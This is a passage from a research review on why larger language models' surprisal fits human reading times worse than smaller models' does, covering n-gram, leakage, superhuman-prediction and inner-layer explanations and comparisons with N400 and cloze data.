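The figure of two billion tokens is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at 512 and 2,000 batches, so the true peak could be between about 1 and 4 billion. The baseline also left out word frequency, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that including it might move the peak.

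The later frequency study used the same models and shows what changes around the peak. During the first 256 batches, the models mostly learned to predict frequent words. They then began to learn rarer ones, which at first improved their fit to reading times. Up to 1,000 batches, models of different sizes had similar surprisals. From 2,000 batches onward, the larger models' surprisals fell below the smaller models', especially for rare words, and their errors on the reading times of those words grew faster. By this account, a small model fits better at the end of training because it lacks the capacity to learn to predict rare words as well as a larger model does.

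Models can also be too small to fit reading times well. In a second experiment, Oh and Schuler trained eight models no larger than the 70M Pythia model for 10,000 batches. At the end, a model with only two layers and vectors of 192 numbers fitted best, and smaller models fitted worse. Plotted against perplexity, the fit of models of all sizes followed one continuous curve, which rose and then fell as perplexity improved. Within this family, size seems to affect the fit mainly by changing how well the model predicts text.

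Oh and Schuler conclude that large models fit reading times poorly mainly because they are trained on so much text. Their previous study had suggested instead that, beyond a certain point, the amount of text matters less than the number of parameters. The Pythia results suggest that both contribute. Larger models fit worse only after a lot of training, but when both have been trained on the same 300 billion tokens, a 12B model fits much worse than a 70M one.

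### Short word sequences

Michaelov and Levy propose instead that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics about one, two or three words at a time, and that large models fit worse because their predictions have moved away from these statistics. N-gram models predict words from such statistics. A unigram model uses only word frequency, a bigram model uses the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two.

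They first counted word sequences, without neural networks, in six collections of text ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. From these counts they computed surprisals for 2,449 words of the Provo corpus. Unigram and bigram surprisals correlated best with reading times, and the correlations fell steadily as the sequences grew from three words to five. Larger collections tended to lower the correlations for the longer sequences but, if anything, slightly raised them for single words and pairs. More data therefore doesn't harm the fit when the model can use only very short sequences.

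They then tested neural networks, using checkpoints from ten Pythia models, two sizes of Open GPT-2 (an open replication of GPT-2) and 22 Gemstone models with 50M to 2B parameters. For each checkpoint, they correlated the network's surprisals across words with n-gram surprisals, to measure how n-gram-like the network is, and separately with reading times. Finally, they correlated these two sets of correlations across checkpoints. The results for gaze duration were as follows.

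| Models | Corpus | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These values are correlations between two lists of correlations. If three checkpoints had surprisals that correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and with gaze durations at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, the correlation between the two lists would be 1, yet even the best checkpoint would account for only 16% of the variance in gaze duration. A value of 0.99 therefore means that the more bigram-like checkpoints almost always fit better, not that bigrams explain nearly all of reading time.

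It also can't show that readers use bigrams. Both correlations rise and then fall during training, and anything else that rose and fell on the same schedule would match them just as well. Neighbouring checkpoints of one model are very similar, so they are far from independent tests. The correlations also don't control for word length or frequency.

The unigram column gives some reason to look beyond word frequency. For Pythia and Open GPT-2, similarity to bigrams tracks the fit to reading times much better than similarity to word frequency does, though for the Gemstone models the two track it about equally well. Bigrams can't be the whole explanation either, because the best neural checkpoints correlate with reading times slightly better than the n-gram counts do. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the networks may estimate the probabilities of uncommon sequences better, or may capture relations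 in meaning between nearby words.

Earlier work by the same group helps connect this account with the two-billion-token peak. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram models. During training, the networks' predictions first most closely matched word frequencies, then bigrams, then longer n-grams. Later, the predictions of larger models diverged more from those of short n-gram models than the predictions of smaller models did. In the Pythia family, similarity to bigrams and trigrams peaks at around 1,000 batches, the same point at which Oh and Schuler found the best fit to reading times.

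Michaelov and Levy use timing to explain why a skilled reader would rely on so little context. Gaze duration averages under 250 milliseconds, and preparing each eye movement takes 110 to 150 milliseconds, so they estimate that a reader starts preparing to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous word. The brain is then still in the N400 period for that previous word and has not yet fully combined it with the rest of the sentence. A bigram prediction requires only that the reader has identified the previous word, so it could be ready in time.

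This argument is plausible for gaze duration but weaker for other measures. First-fixation duration, the earliest measure, was usually more closely related to trigrams than to bigrams, which Michaelov and Levy find surprising. Larger models also fit self-paced reading worse, even though readers who press a button for each word aren't bound by the timing of eye movements. Michaelov and Levy argue that in ordinary, coherent text, the effect of the wider context on reading time is small compared with that of short sequences.

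Zhu and colleagues tested the n-gram account on Chinese and got mixed results. On the HKP news corpus, checkpoints that were more similar to bigrams or trigrams tended to correlate better with reading times, with coefficients between 0.85 and 0.99. On the GECO-CN novel, the coefficients for this relationship were all negative. The next table shows how far the 1.4B model had fallen from its peaks by the end of training. The first column of figures gives the drop in the correlation between its surprisals and trigram surprisals, and the second gives the drop in ΔLL for gaze duration.

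| Corpus | Fall in similarity to trigrams | Loss of fit |
|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | 0.19 | 1% |
| HKP | 0.19 | 27% |
| MECO | 0.32 | 84% |

The model moved equally far from trigrams on both Chinese corpora, but its fit fell by over a quarter on HKP and hardly at all on GECO-CN. Moving away from short sequences is therefore not enough to make a model fit worse. The test is not decisive, because the n-gram counts came from Chinese Wikipedia, which may not represent the language of a novel well. Larger models fit the English GECO corpus worse, even though it is a detective novel like GECO-CN. This result, like the one for Natural Stories, counts against genre as the full explanation.

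### Memorized test texts

If the training data included test passages, a larger model would probably recall more of them word for word. The poorer fit of larger models, known as inverse scaling, would then be an artefact of the test.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched for the passages of five English corpora in two training sets: the text used to train Pythia, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. For each passage, they found the longest run of tokens that also appeared in the training set. Only the Provo corpus had passages that appeared in full, and most of these occurred fewer than ten times among the billions of tokens.

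They trained three new models, with 28M, 70M and 162M parameters, on about 21 billion tokens of text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five corpora. They then deliberately leaked the test passages by training the models on them for a few more steps. This worsened the fit, especially for the larger models. Inverse scaling therefore occurs without leakage, though leakage can exaggerate it.

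This is stronger evidence than the earlier leakage test by Wilcox and colleagues, which did not compare model sizes. However, the search could detect only exact matches, not paraphrases, and the largest new model is much smaller than the 66B OPT model. The filter also removed copies of the test passages but not other texts containing the same facts. A model trained without a particular article about Elvis Presley may still have been trained on hundreds of others that mention his birthplace.

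### Superhuman prediction

Knowledge of this kind is central to the broadest proposed explanation. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that large models fit reading times worse because they predict words better than people can. Their example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Readers who don't know or have forgotten this fact cannot predict the last word. A large model very likely can, because it has trained on far more text than anyone could read and retains much more of it. An English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion.

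Oh and Linzen extend the argument from facts to idioms and famous documents, which a model can memorize after seeing them a few times. They also point to short-term memory. A transformer can directly access every earlier word in its context window, whereas people forget much of what they have just read. Limiting a model's access to earlier words often improves its fit to reading times.

The experiments on rare words give some support to both parts of the argument. In the frequency study, cutting the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens raised the surprisals of rare words more for larger models, so these models had been using distant text more. But even with nine tokens, larger models predicted rare words better. A shorter memory would therefore remove only part of their advantage.

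Predicting words better than people do causes a poor fit to reading times only when the advantage is concentrated on certain words, as it is on rare ones. The model that comes closest to people's own guesses is also not necessarily the best model of reading, since model surprisal predicts reading times better than cloze responses do. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) sets out to explain this difference. One likely reason is that cloze data are imprecise for unlikely words.

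Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their hypothesis as observational and preliminary, because most reading-time corpora use ordinary text and don't vary what readers know or have to remember. Their suggestions for making models more human-like include training on less text, making models unlearn facts that most readers don't know, and changing the training objective to reward predictions close in meaning to the correct word. A reader who has never heard of Tupelo still expects the name of a city, and they suspect that large models' predictions are spread less widely than people's.

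### Which explanations compete?

The explanations based on word frequency, training and superhuman prediction are largely compatible. Long training lets a model learn when rare words occur, and a large model learns more of this than a small one, so it predicts words better than readers can. Evidence for one explanation is usually evidence for the others, so they shouldn't count as three independent findings.

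The n-gram account overlaps with them, because a model that gets better at predicting rare words from a wide context also becomes less like a bigram model. The accounts disagree mainly about readers. Oh and Linzen think readers would predict "Tupelo" if they had the relevant knowledge and could recall it. Michaelov and Levy's account implies that even a reader who knows the fact might look at the word for nearly as long as one who doesn't, because the preceding word, "of", gives almost no clue to what comes next.

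Oh and Linzen propose an experiment that could help decide between them. Researchers would record reading times for sentences about real people and places, then ask each reader which facts they already knew. If knowing a fact clearly shortened gaze durations on words like "Tupelo", that would count against the n-gram account. If it shortened only later measures, such as total reading time, that would support the timing argument.

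Neither side has explained why larger models fit better on GECO-CN, or why GPT-2 Medium fits better than GPT-2 Small on OneStop. Both sides also judge a model by its last layer's predictions. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that a large model's earlier layers may match readers better than its last.

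## Do the inner layers of larger models make more human-like predictions?

Predictions from a model's inner layers often fit reading times better than predictions from its last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi and colleagues argue that larger models fit human data as well as small ones, or better, when researchers judge each model by its best layer. Later studies support the advantage of inner layers, but the evidence that larger models benefit more from it is weaker, partly because these models have more layers to choose from.

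### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the steps that normally turn the last layer's vector into next-word probabilities and applies them to an inner layer's vector, skipping the layers in between:

p(word | context, layer l) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(hₗ))[word]

Here hₗ is the vector that layer l produces at the last token of the context. LayerNorm rescales its numbers to a standard range, as the model does before its usual output. The matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying it by the vector gives every token a score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. The surprisal at layer l is then calculated from the actual word's probability in the usual way.

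Suppose, to invent a case, that the vocabulary has only three words and the context ends in "Elvis".

| Next word | Score, inner layer | Probability | Score, last layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presley | 1 | 24% | 4 | 91% |
| was | 2 | 67% | 1 | 5% |
| sang | 0 | 9% | 1 | 5% |

"Presley" has a surprisal of 2.0 bits at the inner layer but only 0.1 bits at the last layer. If readers slow down at the name, the inner layer's surprisal will fit their reading times better.

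The method works because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so inner vectors stay roughly in the format that the final steps expect. The match is imperfect, though. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in one GPT-Neo model the logit lens favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network, and that it struggles with other models, including OPT 125M. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

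p(word | context, layer l) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))[word]

Researchers train the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ on ordinary text, using no human data, to make the resulting predictions as close as possible to the last layer's.

Results from both lenses should be interpreted with caution. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, but not what the model will output or what information it uses internally.

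### Which layers fit which measures

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 30 models from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 14M to 72B parameters and 6 to 80 layers. (Their earlier preprint covered 21 models, up to 66B.) They used the logit lens on all 30 and the tuned lens on the 14 for which trained lenses were available. The human data came from 15 datasets, by their count, covering gaze durations, self-paced reading, the Maze task and the N400. For every layer, they computed ΔLL against a baseline that included word length, word frequency and the surprisals of the two previous words.

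The table shows some of the logit-lens results, averaged over models and over each fifth of the layers. The values are ΔLL multiplied by 1,000 and are best compared within a row.

| Texts and measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 14.13 | 14.78 | 14.92 | 13.38 | 9.84 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.11 | 23.39 | 22.83 | 15.77 | 6.53 |
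| Natural Stories, self-paced | 9.85 | 9.75 | 8.44 | 5.68 | 2.67 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.18 | 3.00 | 5.69 | 12.06 | 23.77 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 6.66 | 5.83 | 6.48 | 7.31 | 10.36 |
| UCL, N400 | 56.86 | 38.04 | 22.77 | 16.07 | 22.58 |

In five of the seven datasets of gaze durations and self-paced reading times, the last fifth of the layers gave the worst fit with either lens. On Dundee, the fit fell by a third between the second fifth and the last. In the preprint by Kuribayashi and colleagues, it fell from 17.75 to 10.44. These figures are averages over many layers, so the worse fit of the last layers does not result from comparing them with a single inner layer that happened to fit well.

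The improvement on Dundee was greatest for long, infrequent words, which fits the finding that large models predict rare words too well. Length and frequency are so closely related (r = −0.7) that the analysis cannot show which matters more.

The contrast is largest in the Natural Stories results, where the texts are the same and only the task differs. Early layers fit self-paced reading best, while late layers fit the Maze task best. Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that early layers match fast responses and late layers match slow ones, such as the N400, which often peaks only after the eyes have moved on. In a regression over all their results, going from the first layer to the last lowered ΔLL (× 1,000) by 11.0 for gaze durations and 7.6 for self-paced reading, but raised it by 2.4 for the N400 and 51.7 for the Maze task. Because N400 studies often record only the last word of a sentence,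 they repeated the analysis on words that end a sentence or clause, and the differences between measures remained.

One possible reason is that early layers use less context. With the tuned lens, surprisals from deeper layers were less like those of a bigram model (r = −0.92) and more like those of OPT 66B (r = 0.95). The bigram result supports the n-gram account of reading times, while the OPT 66B result is expected because the tuned lens is trained to imitate the last layer. The Maze task forces people to keep the sentence in mind, so layers that use more context should predict its response times better. The task also produces less spillover, so its times may capture the whole effort of processing a word, whereas a gaze duration captures only the beginning.

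The speed of the response cannot fully explain which layers fit best. Nusbaumer and colleagues' self-paced readers spent longer on the main verb of even a simple sentence than the N400 takes to peak, yet early layers usually fit self-paced reading best. On the UCL sentences, Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested the P600, a brain response at 500 to 700 milliseconds, and the time readers spent on a word during a second pass. Both are late measures, yet the earliest fifth of the layers fitted them best. Results for the N400 itself are inconsistent. The best layer was in the last two fifths in only five of the eight N400 datasets, and on the UCL data the earliest layers fitted best with the logit lens but the last layers did with the tuned lens.

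Which layer best matches human reading also depends on the type of sentence. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues found that later layers better capture the difficulty of sentences with hard syntax, while earlier layers better capture ordinary reading, as reported by Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*. The same reader doing the same task may therefore match different layers at different points in a text.

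Comparisons between eye-movement measures give the timing idea more support. Hayakawa and Saggion studied people reading English as a second language and averaged the depth of each model's layers, weighted by how well each layer fitted the reading times. Among readers with large vocabularies, the average was deeper for total reading time than for gaze duration in all 12 models, though only by about 5% of the network's depth. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) covered five languages and used the layers' whole vectors instead of surprisal. Vectors from early layers predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal, but surprisal was better for total reading time. The best predictor varied greatly between languages.

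### Size and the best layer

To test the effect of size, Kuribayashi and colleagues correlated the ΔLL of each model's best layer with the logarithm of the model's parameter count. They did this for every set of human data and both lenses, which gave 34 correlations. Their average was significantly above zero, so larger models tended to fit better. When they used only the last layer, the effect of size was mixed. The significance test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the 34 correlations as independent, although they come from the same models and often from the same human data.

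The main exception is Maze times on Natural Stories, which larger models fitted worse even at their best layers. Late layers fit Maze times best, so choosing an earlier layer helps little.

Results in other languages are mixed. In a preprint, Kuribayashi and colleagues used the logit lens on five multilingual models, from 564M to 7.5B parameters, to predict gaze durations in 13 languages from the MECO corpus. With the last layer, larger models generally fitted worse. The best layer reversed this in only four languages: Finnish, Greek, Russian and Spanish. The published version drops the three languages that the models do not support. In the other ten, choosing the best layer always made the effect of size less negative, and the best layer beat the last in 43 of 50 cases.

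The multilingual results also weaken the link between early layers and gaze duration. In 11 of the 13 languages, including English, the best fit came from the fourth or last fifth of the layers. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that multilingual models process every language in an English-like form in their middle layers, which would distort the predictions there. This would not explain why later layers also fitted best in English. In a follow-up with three German-only models, larger models did fit better at their best layers, but three models are too few for a firm conclusion.

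### Choosing the best of 80 layers

Scoring each model by its best layer favours models with more layers, even if none of those layers is better. Suppose every layer of every model has a true score of 10, and measurement error adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the best of 6 layers will score 11.3 on average and the best of 80 will score 12.4. Neighbouring layers make similar predictions, so their errors are similar and the real bias is smaller, but it is in the same direction as the reported effect of size. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that the 2025 study chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, then scored it on the same data.

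Kuribayashi and colleagues partly address this concern with win rates. For each model with at least a billion parameters, they calculated the share of layers that beat the best last-layer score in its family. The share was typically about 80%, so most of the high scores do not depend on a single layer that happened to do well. But it varied a good deal. On Dundee, it was 0% for the 1B Pythia model, 32% for the 1.4B and 81% for the 12B, and it rose from 10% for the 3B Qwen model to 94% for the 72B. Several of the preprint's win rates for the tuned lens were only 35% to 42%.

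Even a high win rate does not show that a large model beats a small one on equal terms, because the score to beat comes from a last layer, often a small model's. The small model's inner layers might beat that score too.

The regression that Kuribayashi and colleagues used to compare measures effectively averages over all layers, which avoids the problem of selecting them. It estimates each model's overall fit, controlling for dataset, measure, lens and layer depth. From the smallest model to the largest, the estimate (× 1,000) rises by 4.0 in Pythia, 1.3 in GPT-2, 0.7 in Qwen and 0.3 in OPT, and falls by 1.0 in Llama. Larger models therefore have some advantage even when no layers are selected, but it is clear only in Pythia, whose smallest models are tiny. The estimates also combine reading times with Maze and N400 data, so they do not show that larger models are better at fitting reading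 times alone.

Hayakawa and Saggion tested more directly whether the advantage of inner layers carries over to new texts. They used 12 models with 4B to 72B parameters and the 12 encyclopedia-style texts that second-language readers read in MECO. For each model, they chose the inner layer that best predicted gaze durations on 11 texts, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this for every text, separately for readers with small and large vocabularies. The chosen layer beat the last layer in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and reader group, so the advantage carries over.

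The gains were small, however, and did not depend consistently on model size. The next table gives the average prediction error at the chosen layer, in hundredths of a log unit (roughly per cent). When surprisal was left out, the errors were 8.96 for readers with small vocabularies and 8.31 for those with large ones.

| Family | Sizes | Small vocabulary: smallest, largest model | Large vocabulary: smallest, largest model |
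|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | 8.87, 8.88 | 8.25, 8.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B, 72B | 8.83, 8.80 | 8.19, 8.16 |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 32B | 8.84, 8.91 | 8.13, 8.27 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 8.86, 8.67 | 8.20, 8.16 |

The largest model did better than the smallest in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. For these readers, the results show no sign of a general benefit from size above a few billion parameters. The test included no models as small as GPT-2 Small, so it cannot show whether a large model's inner layers do better than a small model's.

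In tests with ten models and eight English corpora, Riccio and Maturo also chose the best inner layer on separate data, but they asked whether the other layers add anything to it. They followed each word's surprisal through the network and calculated the average depth at which it changed, giving more weight to bigger changes. In a four-layer network, a word whose surprisal goes 10, 4, 3, 3, 3 has an average depth of 0.16. A word whose surprisal goes 10, 10, 9, 6, 3 ends at the same value but has an average depth of 0.70.

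People read late-settling words, and the words after them, more slowly than equally surprising words that settle early. Adding the depth at which a word settles to the regression improved predictions on new data, even when the regression already included surprisal from the last layer and the best inner layer. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers. However, it was only about 2% as large as the gain from last-layer surprisal, and it varied so much between corpora that the average was not significantly different from zero. The typical depth barely changed with model size, from 0.41 in GPT-2 Small to 0.38 in GPT-2 XL, so it is unlikely to explain why larger models fit reading times worse.

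## Do larger models better predict the N400 and people's own guesses?

Larger models generally predict the N400 better, even with the ordinary last-layer predictions that tend to fit reading times worse as models grow. Their predictions also come closer to the words people supply when continuing a sentence, although they still give those words too little probability. Researchers don't yet know how much of the difference between the N400 and reading-time results comes from the brain response itself and how much from the sentences used in N400 studies.

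### Early comparisons with the N400

Cloze probability was long the standard predictor of the N400. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) tested whether language models could predict it better. They used recordings from nine British laboratories, where people read sentences one word at a time, and analysed 14,456 responses to nouns. They left out nouns that nobody had supplied in the cloze task. This favoured cloze probability, which cannot distinguish between words that all score zero.

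They converted the cloze probabilities to surprisal, which improved their fit, and compared them with surprisals from eight models. The last column shows how much each predictor improved a regression predicting the N400, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic.

| Predictor | Parameters | Training words | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B | Under 300B | 39.6 |
| ALBERT | 206M | 3.3B | 35.8 |
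| RoBERTa | 355M | About 33B | 33.7 |
| Human cloze answers | – | – | 31.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | About 8B | 23.4 |
| Transformer-XL | 285M | 103M | 18.6 |
| JRNN (recurrent) | 1.04B | 1B | 13.0 |
| GRNN (recurrent) | 72M | 90M | 6.8 |
| BERT | 334M | 3.3B | 0.0 |

GPT-3, ALBERT and RoBERTa predicted the N400 better than people's own answers (the cloze data) did. GPT-3's regression is about 50 times as likely as the cloze regression to be the better one (e raised to half the difference of 7.8). RoBERTa's is only 2.7 times as likely. Adding the cloze data to a regression that already contained GPT-3's surprisal did not significantly improve it (p = 0.87).

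Parameter count doesn't explain the ranking. BERT and RoBERTa are almost the same size but far apart in the table, and ALBERT did better than a GPT-2 model with seven times as many parameters. ALBERT's count is somewhat misleading, though, because its layers share weights. Most of the transformers did better than the two recurrent networks. However, newer recurrent models can match transformers, according to *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024).

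Models can predict the N400 better than cloze answers do, partly because they assign different probabilities to words that nobody would write. Given "Jack studied medicine in a university and works as a", people write "doctor" and nobody writes "patient" or "tenant", yet "patient" produces a smaller N400 than "tenant". Michaelov and colleagues note that surprisals from both recurrent networks in the table capture this difference, so a model doesn't have to be large to pick up some of the relations in meaning that affect the N400.

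A 2022 comparison of 43 transformers, *The more human-like the language model, the more surprisal is the best predictor*, found that OPT-6.7B and GPT-J (6B) were reliably the best at predicting the N400. Michaelov (2024), in *Understanding the role of statistics in the predictive processing of language*, notes that in those results the fit improved with every increase in size in the XGLM family, from 564M to 7.5B parameters, and improved less regularly with size in OPT, GPT-Neo and GPT-2. The largest XGLM model still predicted the N400 less well than the smaller OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, so size was a better guide to fit within a family than between families.

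### Opposite trends in one family

Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, separated size from training by using Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters, at checkpoints from no training to 300 billion tokens. They used each checkpoint's surprisals to predict N400 data from nine published studies and reading times from Dundee, Brown, Provo and Natural Stories. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion:

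AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the regression estimates and L is its likelihood. A lower AIC is better. When k is the same, a fall of 2 in AIC corresponds to a gain of 1 in log-likelihood, so AIC and ΔLL rank language models in the same order on the same data.

Michaelov and Bergen then tested how AIC varied with model size and amount of training, before and after two billion training tokens, where Oh and Schuler had found the best fit to reading times.

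| Change in the model | Fit to the N400 | Fit to reading times |
|---|---|---|
| More training, up to 2 billion tokens | Poor throughout, no change | Better: χ²(1) = 10.21, p = 0.030 |
| More training, after 2 billion tokens | Better: χ²(1) = 24.02, p = 0.0001 | Worse: χ²(1) = 10.19, p = 0.030 |
| Larger size, after 2 billion tokens | Better: χ²(1) = 24.31, p < 0.0001 | Worse: χ²(1) = 11.20, p = 0.025 |

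After two billion tokens, further training also improved the N400 fit more for larger models (χ²(1) = 8.87, p = 0.044). The χ² values measure the strength of the evidence for each trend, not the trend's steepness. The p-values appear to be corrected for the number of tests, since a χ² of 10.2 would otherwise give a p-value of about 0.001.

An earlier version of the study, in Michaelov's dissertation, gives results for each dataset. It covers seven Pythia models with up to 6.9B parameters, the same nine N400 studies (about 72,000 recorded responses) and two sets of reading times. Michaelov used a test that compares pairs of checkpoints and counts how often the later one fits better. The next table shows some of the results for training after about two billion tokens, with the signs reversed so that positive values mean improvement. A value of 1 would mean the fit improved at every step, and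 −1 that it worsened at every step.

| Human data | 14M | 160M | 1.4B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N400, Federmeier and colleagues (2007) | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| N400, Nieuwland and colleagues (2018) | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| N400, Szewczyk and colleagues (2022) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Provo, go-past duration | −0.05 | −0.74 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
| Brown, self-paced reading | −0.90 | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.95 |

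Fit to the N400 tended to improve in 61 of the 63 combinations of model and study, though not always significantly. Fit to reading times tended to worsen in all 14 combinations. On the Brown corpus, fully trained models fitted reading times worse than untrained ones. An untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability, so its surprisal for a word depends on little more than how many tokens the word has.

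The nine N400 studies are not fully independent, because five of them use the sentences from the 2007 study by Federmeier and colleagues or variants of them. The main exception in the table is one of these five, the 2022 study by Szewczyk and colleagues, who added adjectives that made the target nouns more or less likely. On those data, the largest models improved very little after two billion tokens.

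### Meaning or different sentences?

Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading times reflect surface statistics, while the N400 depends more on meaning. They base this partly on how the models develop during training. The fit to reading times improves during the first two billion tokens, when the models make most of their progress in simple next-word prediction. The fit to the N400 improves afterwards, when the models get better at producing text that makes sense. This agrees with Michaelov and Levy's argument that the eyes usually move on before the brain has fully combined a word with its context.

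The evidence from benchmarks, which are standard tests of language models, isn't specific enough to confirm this account. In the dissertation, fit to the N400 rose with scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people generally need the whole passage to guess it. The correlations across the nine studies were between 0.57 and 0.91. They were just as strong for perplexity (0.60 to 0.91) and nearly as strong for a test of grammar (0.54 to 0.83). All these abilities improve together as models grow and train, so the correlations can't show that the ability to use meaning is what improves the fit.

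The correlation was weaker for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Michaelov suggests that this may support the role of meaning, because the designers of WinoGrande excluded items that a model could solve by associating words with their context. However, only the largest models scored much above chance on WinoGrande, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure.

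A more serious problem is that the N400 and reading-time data come from different kinds of text. The N400 studies used sentences written for experiments and typically measured the response to one noun or other content word in each. The reading-time corpora consist of natural text and include nearly every word. In natural text, a large model's low surprisals for names can also worsen the regression's predictions for function words, which is much less of a problem when all the target words are of a similar type.

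Michaelov also suggests that the models may have seen the natural texts during training, but the later experiments by Oh, Zhu and Schuler make this explanation unlikely.

Experimental sentences also often make the wider context matter by design. Brothers and Kuperberg's reading experiment, which *Clozing the Gap* describes, included these two sentences:

- Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class.
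- Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses in class.

In the cloze task, about 91% of people supplied the target word in sentences like the first, compared with about 1% in sentences like the second. The four words before "glasses" are the same, so a trigram model would give it the same surprisal in both. Brothers and Kuperberg found that reading times nevertheless varied with cloze probability. Reading speed thus responds to the wider context when little else varies, and larger models might fit reading times better on such sentences. Nusbaumer and colleagues' experimental sentences, on which middle-sized models often did best, don't settle whether they would, because those sentences varied grammar rather than how predictable a word was from meaning.

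The best test would measure the N400 and reading times on the same sentences and compare models of different sizes on both. De Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023) provide suitable data in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*. They added predictability measures to 1,726 words that already had EEG recordings, self-paced reading times and eye-movement data. Once they allowed for spillover, people's ratings of each word's predictability were the best predictors of all three.

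On shared sentences, human ratings of word expectedness predicted both the N400 and reading times best. This is some evidence against a sharp division between meaning and surface statistics, but it doesn't test the effect of model size. It is also compatible with the finding that some models predict the N400 better than cloze answers do, because people can rate one unlikely word as more expected than another even if they would never write either.

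### People's own guesses

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares the predictions of Pythia models from 14M to 2.8B parameters with people's completions of 3,085 English sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 responses. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often answered "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The 160M model's five most likely next tokens included "new" and "pest". The 2.8B model's five were "swarm", "bee", "h", "was" and "colony", where "h" and "was" may be the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

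For simplicity, Jacobs and Grobol used only the probability of each answer's first token. This can overstate the answer's probability, because other words can begin with the same token. Even so, all the models gave people's answers too little probability. The best was a 2.8B model trained on deduplicated text. Its probabilities correlated with cloze probabilities at 0.49, but it gave only about 25% to words that 75% of people had supplied.

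Part of this shortfall could arise because a model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary, including words that nobody wrote. Jacobs and Grobol therefore also rescaled the probabilities to cover only people's answers:

rescaled p(word) = p(word) / total p of all the answers people gave

Suppose a model gives "hive" a probability of 0.10 and people's other answers a total of 0.30. The rescaled probability of "hive" is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Most of the shortfall remained after rescaling, except for the most popular answers, whose rescaled probabilities may have been slightly too high.

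Larger models generally ranked people's answers more accurately. They also resembled a 5-gram model less, with the correlation falling from 0.57 for the 70M model to 0.44 for the 2.8B one. People's answers correlated with the 5-gram model at 0.18. Relying less on short word sequences may therefore bring a model closer to people's guesses, though it usually worsens the fit to reading times. Longer training also helped, but with diminishing returns and a decline at the very end.

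The evidence that larger models come closer to people in meaning is weaker. Jacobs and Grobol built one map of word meanings from the sentences in which people gave each answer and another from the sentences in which a model did. For each word, they compared its 20 nearest neighbours on the two maps:

overlap = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

The average overlap was 48.7% for the 70M model and 49.8% for the 2.8B model. Two lists of 20 words that share 13 have an overlap of 13/27, or 48%, so making the model 40 times larger added only about a fifth of a shared word per list. The increase was statistically significant, but size had no significant effect with shorter lists. Larger models generally did better under a second method, which was based on which words appeared as answers to the same sentences.

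### Why better guesses can go with a worse fit to reading

Jacobs and Grobol begin their abstract by stating that larger models predict eye movements and reading times better, the opposite of what Oh and Schuler found. They probably meant "smaller", because in the body of the paper they cite Oh and Schuler for the finding that larger models do worse and contrast it with their own cloze results. As written, the sentence resembles the older finding by Wilcox and colleagues that better next-word prediction goes with a better fit to reading times. Jacobs and Grobol have no new reading-time data, so the two papers don't disagree about the evidence.

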